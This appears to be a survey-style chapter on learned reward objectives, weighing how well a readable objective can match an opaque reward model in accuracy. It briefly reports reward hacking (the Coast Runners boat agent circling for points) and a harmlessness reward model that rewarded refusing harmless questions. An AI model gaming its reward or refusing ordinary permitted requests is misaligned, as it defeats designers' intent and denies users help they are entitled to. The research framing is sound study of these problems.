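# The trade-off between fidelity and inspectability in learned objectives

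## Learned objectives and the forms they can take

A learned objective scores outcomes using a function that developers fit to human judgments or behaviour instead of writing it by hand. They then train a second system to score well on it, or use it to pick the best of several outputs. For language models, the usual learned objective is a reward model, a neural network that takes a request and a reply and returns a single number. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen et al., 2025) describes reward models as proxies for human preferences. Developers use them to select training data, to train the language model and to rank candidate answers before a user sees one.

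A reward model can have billions of parameters, and nobody can tell what it rewards by looking at them. Developers can instead restrict the objective to a form that people can read, such as a short decision tree or a list of written principles. This restriction increases inspectability, which is how well a person can read an objective, predict its outputs, trace those outputs to causes and change them deliberately. But it may reduce fidelity, which is how closely the objective reproduces a stated target such as human labels or what people intend.

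### Why developers do not write the objective by hand

Some goals are easy to write down, such as winning at chess, which needs only the rule for who has won. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) contrasts such goals with tasks like having a robot clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and no one knows which function amounts to a clean table. A designer can try an approximate reward, but training will often produce behaviour that scores well on it without doing what the designer wanted.

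A much-cited case comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). As DeepMind (2020) retells it, the designers wanted an agent to finish the course quickly in the boat-racing game Coast Runners, and they gave it points for hitting green blocks along the way to help it do so. The agent went in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly. This is called reward hacking, which *AI Finds A Way* (2026) defines as finding an effective but unintended way to obtain reward, often by optimising the objective exactly as the designers specified it.

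The difficulty is worse with language, because many requests have no correct answer to check against. In *Lecture 8* of a course on training language models, Lambert gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. There is no formula for choosing the better poem, but most readers can pick one. People can reliably judge between two answers even when they could not yet write the better one themselves, so most learned objectives are learned from comparisons.

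### From preference pairs to a score

A preference pair is two responses with a label marking which one a judge preferred. In a typical pair from Lambert's *Lecture 2*, both responses explain in one sentence why the sky is blue, but one cites the scattering of short wavelengths and the other trails off into "the atmosphere and stuff". The judge may be a person or, more cheaply, another language model.

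Christiano and colleagues ran three processes side by side. An agent acted in a simulated world to maximise the reward network's current predictions. Contractors watched pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and marked the better clip, which took them three to five seconds on average. A learning algorithm kept refitting the reward network to all the comparisons so far, splitting ties equally between the two clips and leaving out pairs that the contractor could not compare. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, a behaviour that the researchers saw no clear way to write a reward for.

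The step from comparisons to scores uses a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) for the score of response A. The Bradley–Terry model then sets

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. Then r(B) − r(A) is −1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the predicted probability that a judge will choose A is 1/1.37, or about 0.73. Fitting adjusts the network to make the labels people actually gave as probable as possible. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of its predicted probability. It is about 0.31 if the judge chose A and 1.31 if the judge chose B. A label for B, the less expected choice, also pulls the two scores together more strongly than a label for A pushes them apart (the slope of the penalty is 0.73 for B and 0.27 for A).

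Only the difference between scores enters the formula, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 0.73. Chess ratings work the same way. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, notes that any part of the score that depends only on the request is equal for both replies and cancels. A developer therefore can't learn anything about that part from comparisons between replies to the same request, however many they collect.

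The formula rests on assumptions that real judges only roughly meet. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give one set of assumptions that would justify it. They assume that each reply has a single fixed value, that each judge adds a personal bias to it, and that the differences between those biases follow a bell-shaped distribution called the logistic. Christiano and colleagues amended the formula to allow a 10% chance that the contractor answers at random, which would change the 0.73 above to 0.71 and keep every prediction between 5% and 95%. Lambert calls the model "a useful approximation, not a law of nature", and notes that preferences drift, depend on framing and are sometimes circular. If judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the formula can't reproduce their choices, whatever values it gives the three replies.

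Sun and colleagues also point out that the data are sparse. A public leaderboard that ranked 130 chatbots with this model used 1.7 million comparisons, so each chatbot took part in more than 26,000 on average. In reward modelling, a given reply typically appears in only one comparison. That is too little data to estimate a separate score for each reply, and the objective must also score replies that no judge has seen. So it has to compute the score from features of the request and the reply, and someone has to decide in advance what kind of computation to allow.

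### Hypothesis classes and two sources of error

A hypothesis class is the set of functions a learning method may choose from. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, illustrates it with an underwater camera that should count passing seabass. Software reduces each picture to two numbers, the size of the main object and the brightness, so each picture is a point in a square. One hypothesis class consists of all straight lines across the square, with pictures on one side of the line classified as seabass. A wider class also includes quadratic curves, and an even wider one includes polynomial curves of every degree. The designer chooses the class, and the learning algorithm then uses labelled pictures to choose one member of it.

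The result can go wrong in two ways, and the total error is their sum:

error of the learned function = error of the best function in the class + (error of the learned function − error of the best function in the class).

The term before the plus sign is the approximation error, which arises when the class is too narrow to contain the right function. No amount of data reduces it. The term in brackets is the estimation error, which arises because a limited sample is not enough to identify the best function in the class. Both terms concern new cases from the same source as the training data. They do not cover the case where a system that optimises an objective produces replies unlike any that the judges compared, which can happen.

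An experiment by Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, shows the difference between error from limited data and approximation error, which comes from the model's form. They generated artificial comparisons among 16 items, first from preferences that Bradley–Terry scores could reproduce exactly and then from preferences that no set of scores could. With 128 comparisons, the predicted probabilities were off by an average of 6.9 percentage points where scores could fit and 10.2 where they could not. With 131,072 comparisons, the errors fell to 2.8 and 6.6. Most of the remaining gap between the conditions is approximation error, which more labels would not remove. An ordinary reward model is therefore already restricted, because it must give each reply a single number, and requiring it to be readable restricts it further.

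Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, analyse that further restriction without defining readability. They assume only that someone has marked a subset of the original class as readable without looking at the training data. The best member of a subset cannot be better than the best member of the whole class, so narrowing the class either raises the approximation error or leaves it unchanged. Estimation error can fall, because fewer wrong functions are available to fit a small sample by chance.

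In an invented example, the best possible network misjudges 10% of preference pairs and the best possible short tree misjudges 14%. After training on 500 pairs, the network might misjudge 20% and the tree 16%, making the tree more accurate. With 500,000 pairs, the network might misjudge 11% and the tree 14%, making the network more accurate. Dziugaite and colleagues conclude that requiring a readable model can lower accuracy, leave it unchanged or raise it, depending on how much the requirement raises the lowest possible error and how much it narrows the gap between that error and the trained model's.

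Learning theory gives a bound on the estimation error that grows with the square root of the class's capacity divided by the number of examples, so four times the data roughly halves the bound. One measure of capacity is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that members of the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane have a VC dimension of three because they can label three points in every way, but not four. A class with a simple formula can still have high capacity. Sterkenburg notes that the sine curves y = sin(αx), which have a single adjustable number α, can fit any number of suitably placed points and so have infinite VC dimension.

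It is doubtful how far this bound applies to today's reward models. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) observes that some networks in practical use learn even though the classical trade-off would predict that they have too many weights to do so. Dziugaite and colleagues allow for this, since a class with enormous capacity in general may have little capacity on the data it is actually applied to. Either way, the theory gives a reason why a narrow class might do as well as a wide one, but only measurement can show whether a particular one does.

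Restricting the form a rule can take can also make a good rule harder to find. Dziugaite and colleagues consider rules made of three lists of conditions, which answer yes when every condition on at least one list is met. A person can read such a rule, but no efficient algorithm can reliably find a good one in that form unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most theorists believe is false. Learning becomes efficient if the learner can express the same rule as one very long list of combined conditions, but few people could follow the result.

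### Five forms a person can read

An auditable form is a hypothesis class whose members a person can read and check. Researchers have fitted objectives in five main ones.

- A decision tree is a branching series of questions with a verdict or score at the end of each branch. *DT-PBO* (2025) describes a way to grow such trees directly from pairwise comparisons.
- A rule list is an ordered set of if–then statements. The topmost statement whose condition holds decides the case, and the rest do not matter.
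- A linear probe is a weighted sum of a network's internal activations, the numbers its units produce, fitted to labels while the network stays fixed. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes the same arrangement for rewards, in which developers train only a new final layer on preference data.
- A sparse dictionary of features re-expresses those activations as a few active entries from a large learned list, using a network called a sparse autoencoder. The objective then attaches a weight to each entry, and a person can read it to the extent that the entries have recognisable meanings.
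- A written set of principles states in ordinary language what a good reply does. It needs an executor to turn the sentences into a verdict, which may be a language model, a vote, a fixed order of priority or a tree.

Some learned objectives also combine these forms. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) mentions reward models that score a reply on concepts people can name, then compute the reward from those scores. It also mentions a system that translates written safety policies into formal logic.

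### The blood-thinner example

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they feel fine and asks for help writing a note to say they are stopping their blood thinners. Reply A contains only the note. Reply B also contains advice to speak to the clinic before stopping. Most people would presumably want B, because blood thinners prevent clots, and a patient can expect to feel fine while the drug is working. If another user wants a note to cancel a gym membership, the note alone is better, because a warning to consult someone first would be a nuisance.

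To get both cases right, an objective must value a warning differently depending on whether the request concerns something dangerous to stop. A score that only adds up separate points for each feature cannot do this. Points for the request being medical go to both A and B, so they cancel in the Bradley–Terry formula, and points for the warning favor the reply that contains it equally in both requests. If a warning were instead worth +2 where stopping is dangerous and −1 where it is not, the formula would predict that 88% of judges choose the reply with the warning for the blood thinners and 27% for the gym.

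A restricted objective may be unable to represent that connection. The danger of stopping is then an omitted consideration, something people care about that the objective does not represent. An opaque network can represent the connection, but it may have learned something else. If warnings in its training data appeared mostly in medical conversations, where judges liked them, it may reward warnings everywhere. That would be a spurious term, a feature the objective rewards only because it correlated with preference in the training data. A person reading a short tree could see that it adds points for any warning. To discover the same problem in the network, someone would have to think of testing it on the gym request.

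Each form therefore raises three questions. What part of human judgment does an objective lose when developers confine it to that form? Which errors does the restriction prevent, or reveal before they do harm? How have researchers measured these losses and gains?

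## What fidelity and inspectability mean and how they are measured

Fidelity is how closely a learned objective matches a chosen target. Researchers use four targets: held-out human labels, the scores of an opaque reward model, a true reward that they wrote for a simulation, and what people would endorse on reflection. They can measure fidelity only to the first three. An objective can match any one of these targets well and the others badly.

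### Four targets of fidelity

Most tests use held-out human labels, which are preference pairs that developers kept out of training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, explain that this method is popular because it requires only the labels, not the true reward behind them. But the labels record only what certain judges chose on certain pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that an objective can score well overall yet fail systematically on one kind of request or for a minority of judges. If one pair in 200 concerns a medicine that is dangerous to stop taking, an objective that gets every such pair wrong loses only half a percentage point of accuracy.

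Comparing a readable objective with an opaque reward model is cheaper than comparing it with human judgments, because the model can score any number of new replies. But a readable objective that closely matches the model also reproduces its mistakes. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes a reward model for harmlessness that gave high scores for refusing harmless questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. A different reward model, which the researchers had not used in training, penalised the same refusals. Agreement with an opaque model therefore gives only a rough indication of how often a readable objective agrees with people. Suppose the opaque model picks the human judge's choice in 75% of pairs, and a readable copy agrees with the model on 90%. The copy could pick the judge's choice in anywhere from 65% to 85% of pairs, depending on whether the model was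 right or wrong where the two differed.

In a simulation, researchers write the true reward and generate labels from it, so they can check the learned objective exactly. In *ABC-Align* (2026), each option is a list of 20 random numbers, and the true reward is a weighted sum of them. The researchers can shift the weights of a "teacher" that supplies extra labels and see how many of its labels become wrong. However, a simulated judge follows the rule the researchers chose, and people may not. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) taught participants one of two rules for choosing the better of two paths. One rule compared the points collected along each path, and the other compared the highest final score still possible after it. Participants then rated how often they agreed with their rule, from 1 (never) to 7 (always). The average was 4.2 for the first rule and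 6.3 for the second. A method that recovers the true reward from simulated judges who count points might do worse with people, who seem to care more about where a path leads.

The remaining target is what people would endorse on reflection. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines this as how far a person, judging by the preferences they hold at the end, still supports what happened. The user who feels fine might choose the bare note today but, after a clot, wish the chatbot had mentioned the clinic. To measure this, researchers would have to decide when to ask, how to ask and which of a person's changing preferences should count.

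Researchers can't simply ask people what matters to them. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), participants ranked urgency as the most important factor in whether they wanted AI help, but it had almost no correlation with their choices, while the effort a task required had a correlation of 0.60. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) found that participants whose decisions depended on very few features still reported more features as relevant. It isn't obvious whether people would, on reflection, endorse their choices or their stated reasons, so a researcher who uses either one as a substitute for reflection is making an assumption.

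### Measures of fidelity

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the objective gives the higher score to the reply that the judge preferred. Random guessing would get 50%. Some tests compare one preferred reply with several rejected ones and count a success only if the preferred reply scores highest. With three rejected replies, random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Agreement is calculated the same way, but with another model's choices in place of a judge's.

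AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also depends on how far apart the scores are. The tester puts each pair in random order and subtracts the second reply's score from the first's. AUC is the probability that this difference is larger for a random pair in which the judge chose the first reply than for a random pair in which the judge chose the second. Suppose the differences are 2 and −0.2 where judges chose the first reply, and −1 and 0.5 where they chose the second. Accuracy is 50%, because −0.2 and 0.5 have the wrong sign. AUC is 0.75, because the difference from the first group is larger in three of the four comparisons between the groups, all except −0.2 against 0.5.

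An AUC depends heavily on which cases the tester includes. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) mentions a model for fertility treatment whose reported AUC was high partly because the sample contained many obvious cases. A fair comparison between two objectives must test both on the same pairs.

Two objectives can agree on every choice and still differ in how confident they are. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures this gap. If the opaque model gives probability p that a judge will choose reply B, and the readable one gives q, the divergence is

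p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

With p = 0.9, a readable objective that gives 0.85 has a divergence of about 0.01, and one that gives 0.6 has a divergence of about 0.23. Both rank B higher, so they score the same on the agreement measure.

Regret measures behaviour instead of predictions. It is the true reward of the best available behaviour minus the true reward of the behaviour that the objective leads to. Suppose three replies have true rewards of 10, 2 and 0. An objective that swaps the top two ranks two of the three pairs correctly, and so does one that swaps the bottom two. A system that picks the top-scoring reply has a regret of 8 under the first objective and 0 under the second. Calculating regret requires knowing the true reward, so researchers report regret mostly for simulations, including those that test tree-shaped rewards.

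In experiments too, predicting labels well is only loosely linked to producing good behaviour. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) found that noisier training labels led to higher regret, as expected. But in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), reward models that differed markedly in how well they predicted preferences led to similar performance across 12 tasks. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cautions that an objective can predict existing labels well but be unreliable on the replies that optimisation favours. Shang and colleagues adjusted pairwise accuracy to give more weight to errors that should do more harm in training. The adjusted measures usually tracked the trained model's performance better than plain accuracy did, though sometimes still weakly.

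### The share-of-signal ratio

Researchers who want to know how much a readable form gives up can compare its AUC with an opaque model's. Since guessing already earns 0.5, they should subtract that from both:

share of signal = (AUC of the readable model − 0.5) / (AUC of the opaque model − 0.5).

If the opaque model has an AUC of 0.80 and a short tree has 0.71, the tree keeps 0.21/0.30, or 70%, of the opaque model's improvement over the chance level of 0.5. Dividing the raw AUCs would give 89%, but by that calculation a coin flip would keep 63%. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) also measures improvement from a baseline of 0.5. *What's In My Human Feedback?* compares readable features with opaque predictors on seven preference datasets.

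The ratio becomes unstable when the opaque model is weak. If its AUC is only 0.55, a readable model with 0.54 keeps 80% and one with 0.52 keeps 40%, a difference that could easily come from the choice of test pairs. The ratio also doesn't measure whether the two models use the same signal. The tree might get its 70% partly from pairs that the opaque model misjudges.

### Why label noise limits accuracy

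Judges disagree, so no objective can match every label. Suppose 80% of judges prefer the reply with the warning in every pair. An objective that always picks that reply matches a randomly chosen judge 80% of the time, and no objective can do better without knowing who the judge is. If the split varies between pairs, the highest possible match rate is the average size of the majority. If half the pairs split 95 to 5 and half split 60 to 40, that rate is 77.5%.

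Noise in preference labels limits the accuracy that even the true reward can reach. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) generated 300,000 labels from the Bradley–Terry model, and 33.6% of them differed from the labels a noiseless judge would have given. The true reward would therefore score 66.4%. A learned objective with 65% accuracy would be close to the best possible on these labels, but poor on labels without noise.

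Researchers need several labels per item to estimate the ceiling for real data. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) splits each item's annotators into two groups, calculates the ceiling from one group and tests classifiers on the other. Using the same annotators for both would fit the ceiling to their particular noise. The paper treats a score above the ceiling as a sign of a mistake, such as leaked test labels, rather than superhuman performance. Developers of reward models usually have one comparison per reply, so they often lack the labels to estimate a ceiling.

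Calling the disagreement "noise" can also hide the fact that the same judges always disagree with the rest. If the same 20% of judges are in the minority on every pair, an objective at the 80% ceiling never agrees with them. More accurate predictions of a random judge's label would not help those judges.

### Completeness and restrictiveness

Economists face a similar problem when they judge theories of human behaviour. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, point out that 55% accuracy would be striking for predicting stock movements from past returns and extremely weak for predicting the movement of the Earth. They propose measuring completeness, the share of the predictable variation that a theory captures:

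completeness = (error of a naive rule − error of the theory) / (error of the naive rule − lowest achievable error).

One of their tests uses 8,906 answers from 179 students, who stated how much guaranteed money they would accept in place of each of 50 lotteries. The naive rule predicts the lottery's average payout and has a mean squared error of 103.81. Cumulative prospect theory, which allows people to give some probabilities too much or too little weight, has an error of 67.38. Predicting each answer from the average of other answers to the same lottery, which approximates the best possible prediction, still leaves an error of 65.58. The theory's completeness is therefore (103.81 − 67.38)/(103.81 − 65.58), or 95%. Nearly all the remaining error comes from differences between students' answers to the same lottery, which no theory based only on the lottery could predict.

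A theory might reach 95% because it is right or because it is flexible enough to fit anything. To tell these apart, Fudenberg, Gao and Liang's *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* measures the theory's restrictiveness. They generate datasets of random answers, requiring only that each answer lie between the lottery's lowest and highest prizes and that a clearly better lottery get a higher answer. They then fit the theory to each dataset as closely as possible and divide its average error by the naive rule's. A restrictiveness of 0 means the theory can fit any such data, and 1 means it does no better than the naive rule.

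On 25 lotteries with gains, prospect theory had a restrictiveness of only 0.28, even though it has just three adjustable numbers. A rival theory called disappointment aversion was more restrictive, at 0.47, but it ruled out much of what the students did, so its completeness was 27%, compared with 95% for prospect theory.

The same test works on opaque methods, because a researcher can feed them invented data without knowing their formula. Fudenberg, Gao and You (2026), in *Could It Have Fit Anything?*, had a language model write a program to predict lottery valuations, either without running any code or with up to 20 rounds of running code. Completeness was almost identical, at 0.988 without running code and 0.989 with it, but restrictiveness was 0.328 without and 0.025 with. The program written with code execution would therefore have fitted almost any pattern. A version of prospect theory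 with two adjustable numbers had similar completeness and a restrictiveness of 0.584. If a short tree predicts preference labels about as well as a flexible network, the tree's success is better evidence of what judges care about, because the tree could more easily have failed.

Counting a theory's parameters is a poor substitute for measuring its restrictiveness. Cueva (2026), in *Theory as Data Compression*, simulated data from two theories with two parameters each. When expected utility theory had generated the data, selection methods that count parameters picked it only 48% of the time, because the other theory was flexible enough to fit the noise. Cueva also notes that completeness and restrictiveness often do not rank two theories, since the more complete one is frequently less restrictive.

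Einsiedler (2026) objects in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* that both measures use only the best-fitting version of a theory, while economists usually have particular parameter values in mind. With values drawn from the published literature, prospect theory kept 66% of its fitted completeness and disappointment aversion kept 3%. For a learned objective, restrictiveness similarly describes all the trees that developers might have fitted, but they deploy only one, which may have faults that the class as a whole does not.

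Completeness also depends on which features the predictor may use. Suppose a tree's only inputs are whether a request is medical and whether the reply contains a warning. If it predicts as well as those inputs allow, its completeness is 100%, even though it can't distinguish stopping blood thinners from stopping a vitamin. Completeness can't reveal a consideration that both the tree and the benchmark omit.

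An opaque reward model that reads the full text is a stricter benchmark, and comparing the readable form against it gives the share-of-signal ratio again. But the opaque model may predict less accurately than is possible, and the ratio then overstates how much of the predictable signal the readable form has kept.

### Five properties of inspectability

Rudin and colleagues define an interpretable model as one that obeys constraints, specific to its domain, that make it easier for people to understand. They doubt that there is a single best definition, and they treat sparsity (using few terms) as only one component. For learned objectives, it helps to separate five properties:

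- Short enough to read: a person can get through the whole objective.
- Possible to simulate by hand: a person can take a new pair and work out the verdict.
- Complete: the text alone fixes the verdict, and no model or judge has to fill gaps. (This is unrelated to the economists' measure.)
- Traceable to data: a person can find the labels that led to a given part.
- Editable with predictable effect: a person who changes a part can say in advance which verdicts will change.

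The principle "Include a warning if stopping could harm the user; otherwise just write the note" is short but incomplete. The executor, such as a language model, must decide whether stopping blood thinners could harm someone who feels fine, and two executors may disagree. For the same reason, an editor who changes "could harm" to "could seriously harm" can't be sure which verdicts will change. *Inverse Constitutional AI* compresses preference datasets into principles and tests them by having a language model reconstruct the original labels, so its results depend on the model as well as the principles.

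A rule list of 3,000 lines could replace the principle. Each line pairs a drug or service with the score for a warning, either plus two points or minus one. This list is complete, and anyone can simulate it by finding the first line that matches the request. Changing the line for one blood thinner affects only the requests that reach that line. If the developers recorded which preference pairs produced each line, the list is also traceable. But hardly anyone will read all of it, so an error on line 2,140 could go unnoticed for a long time.

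A short tree lacks at least one of the five properties if a language model answers its questions. For example, if the first question is "Is it dangerous to stop?", the language model has to answer it for each request, which leaves the same gap as the written principle. Rudin and colleagues distinguish models whose full calculation people can understand from those where they can understand only part of it, and such a tree belongs in the second group.

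*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes a reward model with too many sparse features for people to interpret by hand, so GPT-4o writes a description of each one from the texts that activate it. One feature, for example, responds to ethical themes such as privacy and respect. If the score is a weighted sum of the features, setting that feature's weight to zero removes exactly its contribution to every reply's score. An editor can therefore calculate the change in any score once the network has run, but can't work out by hand which replies will activate the feature.

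Length is easy to measure by counting words or branches. Researchers can test whether people can simulate an objective by asking them to predict its verdicts on new pairs. They can measure completeness by giving the same text to two executors and comparing their verdicts. Some studies use simpler counts. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* counts how many of up to 32 features have a written description that passes a statistical test. Its sparse method produced over four times as many such features as the corresponding method without sparsity. An objective could do well on that count even if nobody could predict which of two replies it would prefer.

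## The argument that a readable model need not be less accurate

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that a model people can read need not predict less well than an opaque one, as many developers assume it must, at least for structured data with meaningful features. One example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that takes more than 130 factors and that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules was about as accurate as COMPAS. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else.

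Rudin explains such cases with an argument in three steps:

1. When labels are noisy, many different models come close to the best achievable accuracy.
2. When many models come close, some of them are usually simple.
3. So a readable model that is about as accurate as the best opaque one often exists.

The statistician Leo Breiman named the phenomenon in step 1 the Rashomon effect in 2001, after a film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crime. The Rashomon set makes it precise. For a hypothesis class F and a margin θ that the analyst chooses,

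Rashomon set = {f in F : error(f) ≤ lowest error in F + θ},

where the errors are those on the training data. If the best model misjudges 28% of cases and θ is 0.01, the set contains every model in F that misjudges at most 29%. F has to include the opaque models as well as the readable ones, or membership would tell us nothing about how the two compare.

*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the effect using a credit dataset with 23 features. An eight-layer neural network predicted defaults with 72.2% accuracy, boosted decision trees with 72.3% and a readable two-layer additive model with 73.8%. A single tree with seven leaves reached about 72%. The models used the data differently. Scrambling one feature, an external estimate of credit risk, raised the loss of the boosted trees by 18% but that of the additive model by only 1%.

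### From noise to many good models

Label noise narrows the measured accuracy gap between models. Suppose one model misclassifies 10% of cases and another 14%. If 20% of the labels flip at random, their measured error rates become 26% and 28.4%. The gap shrinks from 4 points to 2.4, so a Rashomon set with a margin of 3 points now includes the worse model.

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, describe a longer route that includes the analyst's choices. They prove that random label flips increase the variance of a model's loss, which rises from 0.09 to 0.19 for the better model in the example above. Higher variance loosens a bound on the gap between training error and true error, so a flexible model is more likely to overfit. An analyst who notices the overfitting in validation will switch to a simpler model class. On four datasets, the tree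 depth selected by validation fell as the researchers added noise.

A larger fraction of the models is near-best in the simpler class. The researchers prove this for trees, under assumptions about how well the leaves classify and how many features are useless, and they observed it for trees or linear models on 19 datasets. When they added up to 25% label noise to 12 datasets, the number of near-best trees rose on average. They also prove that noise in the inputs increases the near-best fraction for ridge regression, a form of linear model. But they acknowledge that the general link between noise and large Rashomon sets (sets of near-best models) is "mostly supported by experiments".

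### From many good models to simple ones

Step 2 also has a proof, but it depends on a strong condition. *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) assumes that similar functions have similar losses, and that every near-best complex model has a simple model within some distance δ. If we pack the Rashomon set with as many separate balls of radius δ as will fit, each ball contains a simple model. The set therefore has at least as many simple models as balls, and a larger set has room for more balls.

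The conclusion depends mostly on the assumption that there is always a simple model close to the good ones. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues consider this reasonable because short trees can approximate deeper ones that do not overfit. But the assumption fails when the simple models lack an input that the good models need. A tree whose inputs do not distinguish blood thinners from vitamins is never close to a network that can tell them apart, however many good networks there are.

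Semenova, Rudin and Parr also prove a result for the case where the simple class is a random sample of the complex one. If 1% of 100,000 models are near-best, a random sample of 526 will include at least one of them more than 99% of the time. They concede that nobody chooses a simple class this way. The fractions they measured on real data are also far below 1%. For trees of depth seven, they consider a fraction of about one in 10³⁹ large, and a random sample would need on the order of 10³⁹ trees to be likely to contain a good one. The practical case for step 2 therefore depends on closeness and on experiments.

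Those experiments covered 38 tabular datasets. When the near-best fraction was large, five methods, from logistic regression to boosted trees, performed within about 5 percentage points of one another. The researchers call such correlations "evidence for (though not proof of)" the idea that their theorems' conditions roughly hold in practice. Their margin θ for counting a model as near-best was also 5 points, which is wide for a learned objective. A reward model with 75% accuracy is only 25 points better than guessing, so a more readable model could lose a fifth of that improvement and still qualify.

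More recent comparisons on tabular data mostly find that readable models lose only a little accuracy. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) reports 82.88% accuracy on 55 datasets, within 0.2% of an opaque counterpart. Each prediction is a weighted average of training labels, and a person can inspect the weights. However, a network places the cases in the space where the method compares them, so a person can trace predictions to the training data but could not simulate the model by hand. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a black box had an AUC of 0.917 and a readable additive model 0.900, so the readable model kept 96% of the black box's improvement over chance.

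### Whether the premises hold for learned objectives

In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) states that for the trade-off to disappear, the outcomes must be noisy enough and the class of simple models must be able to represent the complex class well enough. Rudin counts computer vision and natural language processing as non-noisy problems, because a picture that contains a chair always contains a chair. Rudin accepts that complex neural networks have proved superior on these problems.

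Preference learning has features of both sides of that division. Its inputs are text, but its labels are noisy, since two judges may well choose different poems about a goldfish. This noise supports the argument, though less than it might seem to. The bound that Semenova, Chen and colleagues use depends mainly on the variance divided by the number of labels, so doubling the variance does about as much harm as halving the dataset. A developer with several hundred thousand comparisons therefore has less reason to choose a simple class.

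Noise can also hide a real difference. In the calculation above, flipping labels brought the two models' measured errors closer together, but it did not make the worse model any better at predicting the original labels. If people want to predict the original labels, a near-tie on noisy labels understates how much accuracy they lose by choosing the readable model.

Some learned objectives are trained on labels with almost no noise, such as those from a language model that always gives the same verdict on the same pair, or from an opaque reward model that developers want to copy. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues point out that when a complicated function generates labels without noise, there can be very few good models. They expect a trade-off whenever someone approximates a model that has already been chosen. The Rashomon argument therefore supports fitting a readable objective to human labels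 much more than fitting one to a reward model's scores.

The condition about representation is harder to meet. In a credit table, someone has already chosen columns they think matter, such as the number of recent credit inquiries. A chatbot's reply is a string of words, so a person or a network has to turn it into columns first. If a network does this, some of the opacity has only moved from the objective to its inputs. *What's In My Human Feedback?* tests the representation condition more directly than any credit table can.

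Behaviour raises a similar difficulty, because a recording of a robot's movements has no ready-made variable for "clean table". *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) verifies that the effect also occurs among policies, the rules by which an agent chooses its actions. Combinations of policies from the Rashomon set could outperform single policies when conditions changed. The paper extends step 1 to behaviour, but it doesn't show that any of the good policies is readable. It also studies policies rather than learned objectives, which score the results of actions.

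### Why a good simple model may be hard to find

Even when all three steps hold, they show only that a good readable model exists. Breiman gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. Rudin replies that he was grading CART, a 1984 algorithm he helped create, not trees in general. CART adds one question at a time and never checks whether a different combination would make a better tree. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues cite experiments in which CART rarely produced a tree in the Rashomon set, even after many runs on different subsets of the data.

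Newer algorithms search for the best tree overall. One found the seven-leaf credit tree in 8.1 seconds. Another lists every near-best sparse tree for a dataset, which lets a user choose among them. But these searches take more computation. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 tabular datasets and found that those that explicitly optimise for sparsity took significantly longer to train. Text could make the search harder still, since a developer could define thousands of candidate features for a reply, compared with 23 in the credit data.

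If a CART tree predicts preferences 4 points worse than a network, short trees might be too limited to predict them well, or CART might have missed a good one. A developer can't tell which without running a better search.

### The objection from rare cases

Even if the search succeeds and a readable objective matches a flexible one on average, the match could hide a serious loss. Suppose 100 of 10,000 comparisons depend on a safety matter, such as whether a reply warns someone who is about to stop their blood thinners. The flexible model gets 90 of these 100 right, while the readable model gets 50, no better than guessing. Each model gets 7,400 of the other 9,900 right.

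| | Safety pairs (100) | Other pairs (9,900) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible model | 90 | 7,400 | 74.9% |
| Readable model | 50 | 7,400 | 74.5% |

Overall accuracy differs by only 0.4 points, so a margin of half a point would put both models in the same Rashomon set. Each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.43 points, so a developer who looked only at the totals might attribute the difference to chance. But on the safety pairs alone, the difference is 40 points, almost seven times its standard error. Nearly equal average accuracy therefore does not rule out an important loss.

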